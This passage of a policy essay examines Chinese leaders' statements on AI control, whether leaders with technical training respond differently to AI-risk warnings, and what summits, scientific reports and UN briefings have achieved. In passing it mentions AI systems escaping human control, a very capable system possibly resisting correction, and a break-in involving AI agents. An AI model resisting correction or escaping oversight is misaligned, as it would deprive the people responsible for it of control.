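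"Controllable" has a similar problem. In 2025 Xi also called for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning not dependent on foreign suppliers. Senior party leaders had used "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, and Sheehan thinks, based on the context, that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. The phrase "under human control" is harder to interpret as a reference to foreign suppliers.

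The Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, put AI oversight in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines and biological hazards and immediately after cybersecurity. The plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere, so Sheehan is confident that the passage was not about censorship. Party commentary was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A People's Daily article by a senior official from Jiangsu province was closer to Western concerns and called for research on "frontier safety technology".

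Even official translations can shift the emphasis. In July 2026 Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English version omits the equal weight given to development, so a foreign reader will come away thinking Xi is more cautious than his Chinese audience would.

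### Is the leadership afraid of catastrophe?

Sheehan argued in 2024 that concern about extreme risks had spread from China's leading scientists and was gaining some ground among top policymakers. He relied on the scientists' research, public statements and government connections, and on documents up to the plenum. But he also wrote that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and quoted a party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

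The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns legislators about extinction, is more hopeful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. At Davos in 2025, for instance, Ding called reckless competition over AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

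These are striking statements from senior officials, and they would be useful to anyone negotiating with Beijing, but MIRI selected them because they were promising. A Chinese analyst could write an equally optimistic memo about Washington by quoting Biden and leaving out Trump's "hoax" posts. The statements also served Chinese interests. The country that is behind in a race has good reason to call it reckless, and most of the official remarks were for foreign audiences. MIRI's quotations from Zeng and Yao are evidence only of those two scientists' views, which were never much in doubt.

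Other contributors to the DigiChina forum thought development and self-reliance came first. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the 2025 session as a plan to win through wide adoption of AI instead of a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw a response to American controls on technology, especially in the passage on chips and software. Their case rests on what Xi spent most of his time discussing, which is strong evidence of his priorities but weaker evidence of his fears, because a leader who feared losing control of AI might still want Chinese chips.

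*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders judge its technology and economy. After introducing rules on algorithms and deepfakes in 2021 and 2022, China issued looser final rules in July 2023, when the party wanted to revive growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns. On this view, a warning will have more effect when China's leaders feel confident enough about technology and the economy to act on it.

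Some of the official concern may be about jobs rather than catastrophe. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI-caused unemployment has risen sharply over two years, apparently among senior officials too. The party also worries about how people will react to that fear. When Xi speaks of AI's risks without naming any, he could be thinking of layoffs at least as much as loss of control over AI.

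Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026 gave both sides new evidence. His first point was about innovation and growth. His second was about risk, and he called for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he attacked countries that stretch the idea of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Near the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent *shikong*, or loss of control. That word is the most useful addition from 2026 to the record of Xi's own language. He didn't explain what losing control would involve, but *shikong* is hard to read as a reference to censorship or supply chains.

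Xi has therefore taken a public stance on keeping control of AI, but national policy still seems to favour growth. When the Politburo met on 30 July to plan the economy, it put AI governance in the last clause of a passage about spreading AI through industry, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence, since an economic meeting would naturally stress the economy. The Politburo also held a study session that day, on military modernisation (Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026)). A better test, which Sheehan suggested in 2024, is whether China gives an institution real power over the safety of the most advanced models. A year later, Singer and colleagues found that the new association had not yet produced rigorous testing of Chinese models.

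A lecture in Shanghai shows how little outsiders can learn from the published accounts. On 25 August 2026 the city's party leaders heard from Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and had argued in 2024 for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Yicai's *陈吉宁：强化基础研究和关键核心技术突破* (2026) gives the title of Zhou's lecture, then the instructions of the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, which cover factories, computing power, finance and talent and include one sentence on safety. Readers cannot tell whether Zhou kept to growth because the party had asked him to or gave a serious warning that officials chose not to publish.

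## Whether leaders with technical training respond differently

Chen Jining, the party secretary whose published instructions after the Shanghai lecture contained one sentence on safety, is an environmental engineer. He has a doctorate from Imperial College London and was president of Tsinghua University, according to Yu's *China's new scientists* (2023). If technical training makes leaders more receptive to warnings about AI, Chen should be among the most receptive politicians.

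People usually claim that leaders trained in science or engineering understand AI risk sooner than others, or take it more seriously. These are separate claims, because a leader could understand the argument quickly and still decide, as some experts do, that the danger is small. Training might also make some leaders more concerned and others less, leaving the average level of concern unchanged.

### How training could help or hurt

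Technical training could help a leader understand arguments about AI risk. Someone who has studied statistics will see fairly quickly why a model that passed every test might still misbehave in a situation the tests left out. Training could also make a leader trust the people making these arguments. A former researcher can tell from how scientists talk whether they are worried or only raising a possibility. Or it could improve appointments, because the leader may know whom to hire and be harder to impress with jargon.

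If understanding matters most, a computing degree should help a leader much more than a medical one, but if trust matters most, a doctor should respond about as well as a programmer. A leader doesn't need technical training to appoint someone to work on AI risks. Rishi Sunak, who studied politics, philosophy and economics, put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

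Technical training could also have the opposite effect. Engineers are used to problems that have solutions, and may assume that controlling AI is another of them. Many people study technology because they like it, which may make them less willing to see it as dangerous. A little knowledge can also mislead. For example, a minister who wrote software in the 1990s may believe that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, which is false of today's models. People trained to find flaws in evidence can also use that skill to dismiss evidence they don't want to accept.

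### Economic growth and reform

Countries that are doing well may choose better-educated leaders, so a simple comparison of growth under different leaders proves little. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) therefore looked at leaders who left office because of natural death or terminal illness, since the timing of these departures should have little to do with the economy. Their data cover more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004.

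When a leader with a postgraduate degree departed, growth fell by 0.713 percentage points on average, compared with 0.05 points when the leader had no such degree. The blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), which quotes these figures, calls the effect large but advises against putting much faith in cross-country studies of this kind. A more basic problem for the question about AI is that the study counts a law degree as postgraduate education, so the result concerns how long leaders studied rather than what they studied.

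*The impact of political leaders' profession and education on reforms* (Dreher, Lamla and colleagues, 2009) examines whether leaders' careers, as well as their education, affected market-liberalising reforms. It covers more than 500 heads of government in 72 countries from 1970 to 2002. Former professional scientists and former entrepreneurs introduced more reforms than most, and the effect for scientists grew the longer they stayed in office. Education had an effect under some statistical methods but not others.

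It isn't obvious why a chemist should favour free markets, and someone worried about AI might not want a leader who is willing to deregulate. But the contrast between careers and degrees is useful, because ten years of failed experiments may change how a person handles evidence in a way that three years of lectures do not.

### Mayors who barely won

Close elections offer another way to compare leaders. Suppose an engineer and a shopkeeper run for mayor in each of 200 towns, and every race is decided by so few votes that rain on polling day could have changed the winner. The towns that elected engineers should then resemble those that elected shopkeepers in wealth, age and hospital beds. If an epidemic later kills fewer people in the engineers' towns, earlier differences between the towns are unlikely to explain it.

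The method makes the towns alike, but not the mayors. Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, points out that educated politicians also differ from others in traits such as policy preferences. He also argues that if voters like educated candidates, an educated candidate who only just won must have had something else that put voters off, perhaps an unpopular policy. A close election therefore measures the combined effect of all the differences between the candidates, of which the degree is only one.

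A campaigner choosing which politicians to brief first only needs to know whether those with science degrees respond better, whatever the reason. But someone who proposes teaching ministers more science needs to know whether the training itself causes the difference, and studies of close elections cannot show that without much stronger assumptions.

The study closest to the claim about AI covers COVID-19 in Brazil. Caser Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023), in *When Science Strikes Back*, begin with the praise Angela Merkel, a former research scientist, received for her handling of the pandemic. They found 98 towns where a candidate with a technical background came first or second in the 2016 mayoral election. To qualify, a candidate needed both a degree and some work experience in science, engineering, mathematics or computing, and doctors did not count.

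In one study's preferred estimate, electing the technical candidate for mayor led to about 103 fewer COVID-19 deaths and 376 fewer hospital admissions per 100,000 people. The researchers think the mayors achieved this through measures such as compulsory masks.

The estimated reduction in deaths is suspiciously large. It exceeds the average death rate in the towns where the technical candidate lost, which was only 80 per 100,000. This is not impossible, because the estimate rests on about 35 towns with close races, where death rates may have been higher. But with so few towns, a handful of unusual ones can produce a large estimate. The standard error is about 40, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 25 to 180 fewer deaths per 100,000. The effect on deaths is no longer statistically significant when Caser Dos Passos and Cubillos keep only races closer than 3 points, or when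 they include races with margins of around 15 points.

Across all 98 towns, those whose mayors had technical training had slightly more deaths, 95 per 100,000 compared with 80, though chance could easily explain the gap. Among the mayors who answered a survey, those with technical training had adopted about as many restrictions as the others, an average of 3.5 out of five compared with 3.7. The study justifies further research, but it isn't a good reason to choose one mayor over another.

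Stronger evidence from Italy addresses the broader question of whether leaders with a college degree in any subject respond differently. *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025) compared towns that narrowly elected a mayor with a degree to towns that narrowly elected one without. Having a graduate mayor cut the probability of excess deaths by 22% and the excess mortality rate by 65% in the first wave of the pandemic, but made no detectable difference in the second. Mattioli and colleagues suggest that by then towns had converged on similar policies and national and regional governments had taken a stronger role.

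If the researchers are right, a leader's personal qualities matter most when a threat is new and there are no instructions for handling it yet. AI risk is at roughly that stage for most governments. But the mayors in the study could have degrees in any subject, not only technical ones, and the researchers treat the degree as a sign of wider abilities, such as deciding well under uncertainty.

Outside emergencies, the record of educated leaders is mixed. *The impact of educated leaders on economic development* reports that night-time lights, a rough measure of economic activity, grew about 3 percentage points faster in Indian constituencies that narrowly elected a graduate. But *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (Bastos and Sánchez, 2025) found that highly educated Brazilian mayors spent money differently from other mayors without getting better results. Its estimates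 suggest some harm to local growth and children's health.

### Scientists in the British Parliament

Studies of MPs are more relevant to how politicians treat scientific subjects. Goodwin's *Do we need more scientists in Parliament?* describes a study of 20 votes on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which set rules for research on embryos. Of the 649 MPs who could have voted, 54 had a degree or a career in science, engineering, mathematics or medicine.

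After accounting for party, the study found no relationship between MPs' technical training and how they voted. MPs with this training were no more likely than others to resist limits on research, break with their party or turn up to vote. Parties had given their MPs a free vote on some of these questions, so party discipline alone doesn't explain the result.

Goodwin warns against concluding that scientists in Parliament are useless. MPs with scientific training had strongly influenced the committee that examined the proposals before the vote, and other MPs may have followed its recommendations. If so, the scientists influenced both groups' votes, and comparing the groups would not reveal that influence.

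Myers and Coffé studied the bills proposed by MPs who are not ministers. In the 2015–17 Parliament, 93 of the 541 MPs with degrees, or 17%, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. MPs with a technical background were no more likely than others to put their name to at least one bill on a scientific subject. But those with both a technical degree and a technical career devoted 35% of their proposals to such subjects, compared with 25% for MPs without that background.

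The difference came from bills these MPs co-sponsored, not from bills they presented themselves. Myers and Coffé suggest that colleagues recruit these MPs to make a bill look more expert. This role would be useful in a campaign about AI, since a physicist's name on an amendment may reassure members who cannot judge the amendment themselves.

The kind of science mattered too. Of the 58 scientific bills, 38 concerned the life sciences, mostly health. Women with a technical degree had a 72% chance of proposing at least one scientific bill, against 30% for men with one, probably in part because more of the women had worked in health. Politicians seem to promote the subjects they know, so there is no particular reason to expect a former nurse or civil engineer to take up AI.

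García Martínez of ControlAI has made the only comparison here that involves AI risk. She had expected her meetings with British politicians to differ by party. Looking back on 140 briefings, she thought other factors shaped the meetings more than party did, including whether the politician had a background in computer science.

This is weak evidence because it is one briefer's impression, without figures, and covers only people who agreed to meet her. Computer science was also just one item in a list that included an interest in environmental problems, previous work on related laws and having a child in the technology industry. Most importantly, she did not say that politicians with a computing background were more likely to agree with her, and they may just have asked harder questions.

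ControlAI knows whom it met and who signed, so it could check whether parliamentarians with technical degrees signed at a different rate. But if 17% of the 126 parliamentarians García Martínez briefed had such degrees, that would be about 21 people. ControlAI could then reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 80% of them signing when fewer than half of the others did.

### China's engineers

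China ought to be the best place to test the claim because so many of its leaders have been engineers. In an extract from his book *Breakneck* in China Books Review, the technology analyst Dan Wang writes that Deng Xiaoping promoted engineers to the highest posts in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2002, Wang writes, all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, had trained as engineers.

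The table lists Wang's figure alongside differing counts from the South China Morning Post's *China's technocrats blast off*, China-US Focus and Yu's paper.

| Year | Body | Members with a technical background |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Standing Committee | 7 of 7, by degree |
| 2002 | Standing Committee | 8 or 9 of 9, by degree |
| 2007 | Standing Committee | 7 of 9, by degree |
| 2017 | Politburo | 2 of 25, counted as "technocrats" |
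| 2022 | Politburo | 5 of 24, counting only scientists who had just joined |

The drop in 2017 depends partly on how "technocrat" is defined. Xi Jinping sat on that Politburo and studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua, as The Nation (2025) notes, but he is not counted as one of the two technocrats because he never practised engineering. After graduating, he became a secretary to a senior military official and then made his career in the party. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, by contrast, spent a decade building dams.

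Estimates also conflict for the wider Central Committee. ThePrint reports that technocrats made up 31.3% of the committee's full members in 2007 and 17.6% after the 2017 congress. MacroPolo (2022), an American think tank's research project on China, reports that their numbers were lowest in Hu's second term, which began in 2007, and then recovered under Xi.

South China Morning Post's *Chen Xi* cites MacroPolo's count of 69 full members with technical backgrounds on the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022, up from 51 five years before. The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top in the Communist Party* (2026) reports that the number of academicians on the committee, meaning scientists and engineers elected to China's national academies, doubled from 15 in 2012 to 30 in 2022. Only seven of the 30 were full members.

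Most of the five scientists who joined the Politburo had done serious technical work. Yuan Jiajun commanded the Shenzhou crewed spaceflight programme, and Ma Xingrui was chief engineer of a satellite programme before he ran China's space agency. Chen Jining was a professor. Zhang Guoqing has a degree in electrical engineering but went straight into managing projects for an arms company. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* also lists five newcomers, but it includes only those with a defence industry background.

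Li Ganjie may have the most relevant experience. He trained as a nuclear scientist and directed China's National Nuclear Safety Administration. Nuclear safety regulators learn to ask what happens when several safeguards fail at once, which is close to what AI safety researchers want leaders to ask. Rocket engineers also know about catastrophic failure, but their main job is to make launches succeed.

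Yu explains that Xi promoted these people because he wanted China to make its own semiconductors, aircraft engines and AI, now that the United States and its allies were restricting what it could buy. All five had also worked closely with Xi, and he chose them for loyalty as well as competence. A leader promoted as part of a campaign for faster technological progress has a strong reason not to argue for slowing down, whatever his technical training taught him.

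### Rule by engineers, or rule by the party?

Wang argues more broadly that engineers run China and lawyers run America, and that each country does what its rulers are good at, such as building railways in China and writing procedures in America. According to the Lowy Institute's summary, he also criticises China's engineers for trying to control society, and condemns the one-child policy as "rural terrorism".

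China's one-child policy shows that scientists in government are not always cautious. Song Jian, a missile scientist, used mathematical models to project the country's population decades ahead, and his projections helped persuade the leadership to adopt the policy in 1980. The leaders trusted a scientist and took a long-term risk seriously, as optimists about technical expertise in government would hope. But they then imposed an extreme remedy on hundreds of millions of people, based on a model that treated families like a system to be controlled.

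If Wang is right about how engineers govern, Chinese leaders may well believe AI is dangerous and still be too confident that they can manage the risks. Xi's 2025 call for monitoring and an emergency response system would fit this reading, but a leader trained as a lawyer could have made the same call.

Critics think the thesis is used to explain too much. Made in China Journal's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'* calls the contrast between engineers and lawyers a familiar cliché and says it avoids the question of how a government can move fast and remain accountable. A ruling party that faces no free elections or independent courts can build a railway quickly regardless of what its leaders studied.

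Careers inside the party probably shape these leaders more than their degrees do. According to MacroPolo (2023), 25 of China's 31 provinces had a technocrat as party secretary or governor in May 2023, up from 11 in 2017, and these officials had spent more of their careers in the provinces than in the central bureaucracy. Someone who has run a province for ten years has had to attract factories, keep order and please superiors. Xi is the clearest example, with a technical degree but more than 40 years in politics.

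Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino" remark at Davos suggests that technical training may make a difference. China-US Focus names him as one of the two technocrats in the 2017 Politburo. But he was speaking for his government, so the remark is weak evidence of his own views.

### Trained leaders elsewhere

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, trained as a doctor. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, she read out the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that AI scientists and company heads had signed that May. She warned that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate science.

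Few leaders of her rank had gone so far. Her medical training would not have taught her how AI models work, so if it helped at all, it was probably by making her more willing to trust scientists. The proposal for a panel is consistent with that. But she quoted the warning without saying how likely she thought extinction was. Her main policy was the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had drafted two years earlier for other reasons, and in the same passage she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

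Her position has since changed with political pressure, and her medical degree cannot explain that change. In May 2025 she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. The Commission later traced this forecast to public statements by the heads of AI companies. That November, under pressure to make European firms more competitive, the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's most important rules.

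Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has a degree in physics and a doctorate in energy engineering, and contributed to the UN climate panel's reports. In November 2025 her government announced plans for Coatlicue, a supercomputer meant to be the most powerful in Latin America. One would expect such a plan if she sees computing mainly as something Mexico lacks.

Sheinbaum's record on COVID-19 shows that research experience doesn't always keep a leader from acting on weak evidence. As mayor of Mexico City, she promoted masks and testing more than the president at the time, who had studied political science. But her city's government also gave patients ivermectin, a drug for parasites, when there was little good evidence that it worked against the virus.

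Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, has a doctorate in mathematics and won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he should be able to follow a briefer's technical arguments. But mathematicians are best at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the dispute over loss of control is mostly about the premises, such as whether a very capable system would resist correction. His case is informative only if one knows what he thought about those premises before anyone briefed him.

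Two members of the US House of Representatives offer a closer comparison. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has a degree in computer science. Both represent California, and they led the House's AI task force together in 2024. Lieu signed the statement on extinction and has sponsored a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Obernolte often tells audiences that the danger is not an army of evil robots, and he worries more about people misusing AI. In 2025 he supported a ban on state AI laws.

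Two men with similar training and the same information reached different conclusions, each in line with his party's general attitude to regulation. Two people are a small sample, but the study of the embryology votes found the same pattern among 649 people.

Technical training may improve a politician's proposals more than it changes how alarmed they are. Bill Foster, a Democrat who spent more than 20 years as a particle physicist and had designed computer chips, helped introduce a bill in 2025 that would require exported AI chips to report their location so that the government could detect smuggling. Most legislators would have had to ask an expert whether this was technically possible.

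Leaders without technical training have done at least as much. Joe Biden, a lawyer, ordered companies to report the results of their safety tests. Sunak held the first AI safety summit. Andy Burnham, who studied English, is trying to broker a global agreement. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president behind the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, has a doctorate in international relations.

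This list does not show that technical training is a handicap. If national leaders resemble British MPs, only about one in six has a technical degree, so a list of six leaders who acted on AI should include about one who does, even if training made no difference. With von der Leyen added to the other four, one in five leaders on the list has a technical degree.

### Thatcher on ozone and climate

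Margaret Thatcher is the best-known case of a scientist in power facing a warning from other scientists. She had a chemistry degree from Oxford and worked as a research chemist before entering politics. In September 1988 she spoke to the Royal Society about the ozone layer and said that humanity might have begun a huge experiment with the planet's climate. The following March she hosted a conference in London to persuade more countries to give up the chemicals that destroy ozone.

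Thatcher's training probably helped her follow the evidence, and it certainly gave her authority when she spoke about it. But her government had been slow to act. In the negotiations before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, Britain resisted the deep cuts that the United States wanted, partly to protect its chemical industry. The American president, Ronald Reagan, was a former actor with a degree in economics and sociology. By the time Thatcher took up the cause, the evidence was stronger and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

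Margaret Thatcher later changed her mind about climate policy. In a 2002 book, she attacked campaigners for exaggerating the danger and using it as an excuse for socialism. Her chemistry degree had not prevented this change or stopped her from resisting cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987. Crispin Tickell, the diplomat who had urged her to make her 1988 speech on climate change, had studied history.

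## What briefings have led to in international diplomacy

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Thatcher came to promote. Governments have not agreed to a comparable treaty on AI. Since 2023 they have held four global AI summits, commissioned two international scientific assessments, and heard from company executives at the G7 and the UN Security Council. The results so far are declarations, voluntary promises, and a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about serious incidents.

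### What a briefing can add to a negotiation

When negotiators accept the same scientific account, they can spend less time disputing the facts and more time deciding what each side should do. Before the Montreal talks, researchers from several countries had published a joint assessment of the ozone layer, so delegates could argue mainly about the size and timing of cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals.

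A briefing can also commit a leader personally. Civil servants can rarely risk offending an ally or an industry, but a head of government who has publicly called a danger serious has a reason to take that risk. Sunak invited China to the Bletchley Park summit and kept the invitation open after Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw it.

Less obviously, a briefing can give a leader confidence that a rival sees the same danger. Suppose two countries can each hold back from the riskiest AI research or race ahead with it, and one leader values the possible outcomes like this:

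| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

If the leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above one-half, so a leader whose estimate rises from 40% to 60% will switch from racing to holding back. Good evidence about the rival's fears could therefore change the decision without changing anyone's interests.

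If the leader thinks that racing while the rival holds back is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from holding back. More confidence in the rival would not change this leader's choice. A briefer would have to persuade the leader that the winner of the race could lose control of its own AI. Trump seems closer to this second case. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes it very hard for them to take strong action together.

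Leaders who share a fear may also be unable to check each other's promises. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It included no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme. AI would be easier to monitor in one respect, because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But from the outside, a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one training a more powerful model. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the number of chips in a building far more easily than a promise not to let AI do AI research.

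Finally, two governments can agree that AI is dangerous when each means the other's AI. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes the United States and China as each seeing the other as the problem. Leaders with these views could agree with everything in the same briefing and respond by building AI faster.

### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

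Scientists gave governments fuller evidence before each summit than before the last, but what governments signed did not get stronger.

| Summit | What leaders heard | What governments signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A British government paper on misuse and loss of control, talks with scientists and executives, and Apollo's demonstration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
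| Seoul, May 2024 | An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* | Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes; 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | The first full report | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, called for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The second full report | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary cooperation, much of it on spreading AI's benefits |

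Diplomats negotiated the Bletchley Declaration in the weeks before the summit, and Britain published the agreed text on the opening day, so the talks at Bletchley cannot have produced it. The briefings that Sunak received in Downing Street that May are more likely to have contributed. His wish to make Britain the home of AI regulation explains why he wanted a summit, but not why he chose catastrophic risk as its subject. The executives and Ian Hogarth probably influenced that choice.

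On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. This agreement was more practical than the declaration, but the summit was less responsible for it, since three of the companies had promised Britain early or priority access to their models months before.

The strongest promise of the summit series came from companies. At Seoul, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of this kind, so the summit mainly spread an existing practice to firms that lacked one. Fear of what the science showed may have motivated some of the companies, but a company that expects a law also has good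 reason to make a voluntary promise before it passes.

The Paris summit suggests that leaders need more than better information. They had a full scientific report, published less than two weeks earlier, with long sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, yet the text they signed contained much less about such dangers than the Bletchley text. Britain refused to sign, partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. The politics had changed since Bletchley. Trump had been in office for three weeks, DeepSeek had just shown that China could compete, and President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

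The New Delhi declaration reflects the host's wish for poorer countries to benefit from AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government endorsed the declaration anyway, which was easy because the text was voluntary. About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley in 2023, but this does not show growing agreement about the danger, since the Bletchley signatories were at least acknowledging that AI might cause a catastrophe.

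Even the summits' titles moved away from the original subject, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. On the whole, the summit texts reflected the host's interests and the political mood in Washington more closely than the science.

### Two scientific assessments

Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an assessment of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Britain provides the secretariat. The interim version appeared in 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio's team also issued two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

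Governments approve the summary of each UN climate panel report line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the summary, but governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't need such approval, so it can be blunter, but governments can more easily ignore it. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the 2025 report, declined to back the next one.

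The report seems to have influenced how governments classify AI risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of officials and experts that July. Participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide the tracking of those risks. Influence is easier to trace through a shared classification than through a shared worry, because two governments are less likely to arrive at the same three categories separately. But the remark is anonymous, and Chinese experts helped with the report, so the ideas may have travelled in both directions.

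The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more political origin than Bengio's other report and a broader mandate, which includes human rights, culture and child safety as well as the dangers that report covers. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 together with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

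According to Tanner and colleagues, the two chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Even so, in July the researchers Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum and their co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's preliminary report had failed to establish its independence.

The panel presented that report in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, at the first session of the Global Dialogue, which was open to all 193 member states. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Most respondent groups, including companies and civil society, ranked safety first. Only governments ranked capacity-building (help with acquiring and using AI) first. A government whose citizens have little access to AI can fully accept what the scientists say about loss of control and still consider access more urgent. The United States sent an adviser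 from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

On 21 September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in, as Aguirre noted. The same day, the 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued their declaration on keeping AI under human control. The panel's warning probably didn't prompt the declaration, because diplomats seldom draft and clear a text among 22 governments in a day. Unless they saw the warning early, they were responding to the break-in itself or to what scientists and executives had been saying all summer.

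### Executives at the leaders' table

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI to the G7 summit at Évian on 15–17 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. At a working lunch, the executives and leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

Nothing in the summit's texts clearly came from the lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, with commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated abuse material. But parents and campaigners had pressed for such measures for years, and officials usually settle G7 texts before leaders meet. A month earlier, on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting, officials had updated the Hiroshima process, under which companies report how they manage AI risks. The leaders' texts didn't mention this process, so if the executives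 asked for common safety rules over lunch, they didn't get even an endorsement of the existing reporting system.

Leaders also talked about sharing information on incidents, and a briefing may have helped here. The G7's finance ministers announced their plan for AI drills four months later. But banks and central banks had been worried about Mythos since April, and could have come up with the same idea without the briefing.

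Other leaders had a separate reason to listen to the companies. The US government had forced Anthropic's Fable off the market only days before, and several US partner countries soon asked for reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A prime minister meeting the head of an AI company that week might well have raised access to models before the risk of human extinction.

Some of these contacts are becoming permanent. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members that brings heads of state together with executives, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Executives could use their access to warn heads of state about losing control of AI, but that subject is rather far from the commission's agenda.

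On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the 15 members of the Security Council only on the dangers of AI. Their companies included both the developer of the agents involved in July's break-in and its victim.

Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had cooperated before over a powerful new technology. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

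The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence and rejected international controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using AI for "digital hegemony". He wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council not to wait for a collapse before organising a common defence.

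China's response was more cooperative than America's on oversight. But open-source cooperation would also help China, which has built its AI industry on open models, and it could make dangerous systems harder to recall. Both governments responded to the warning about AI with positions that already suited them.

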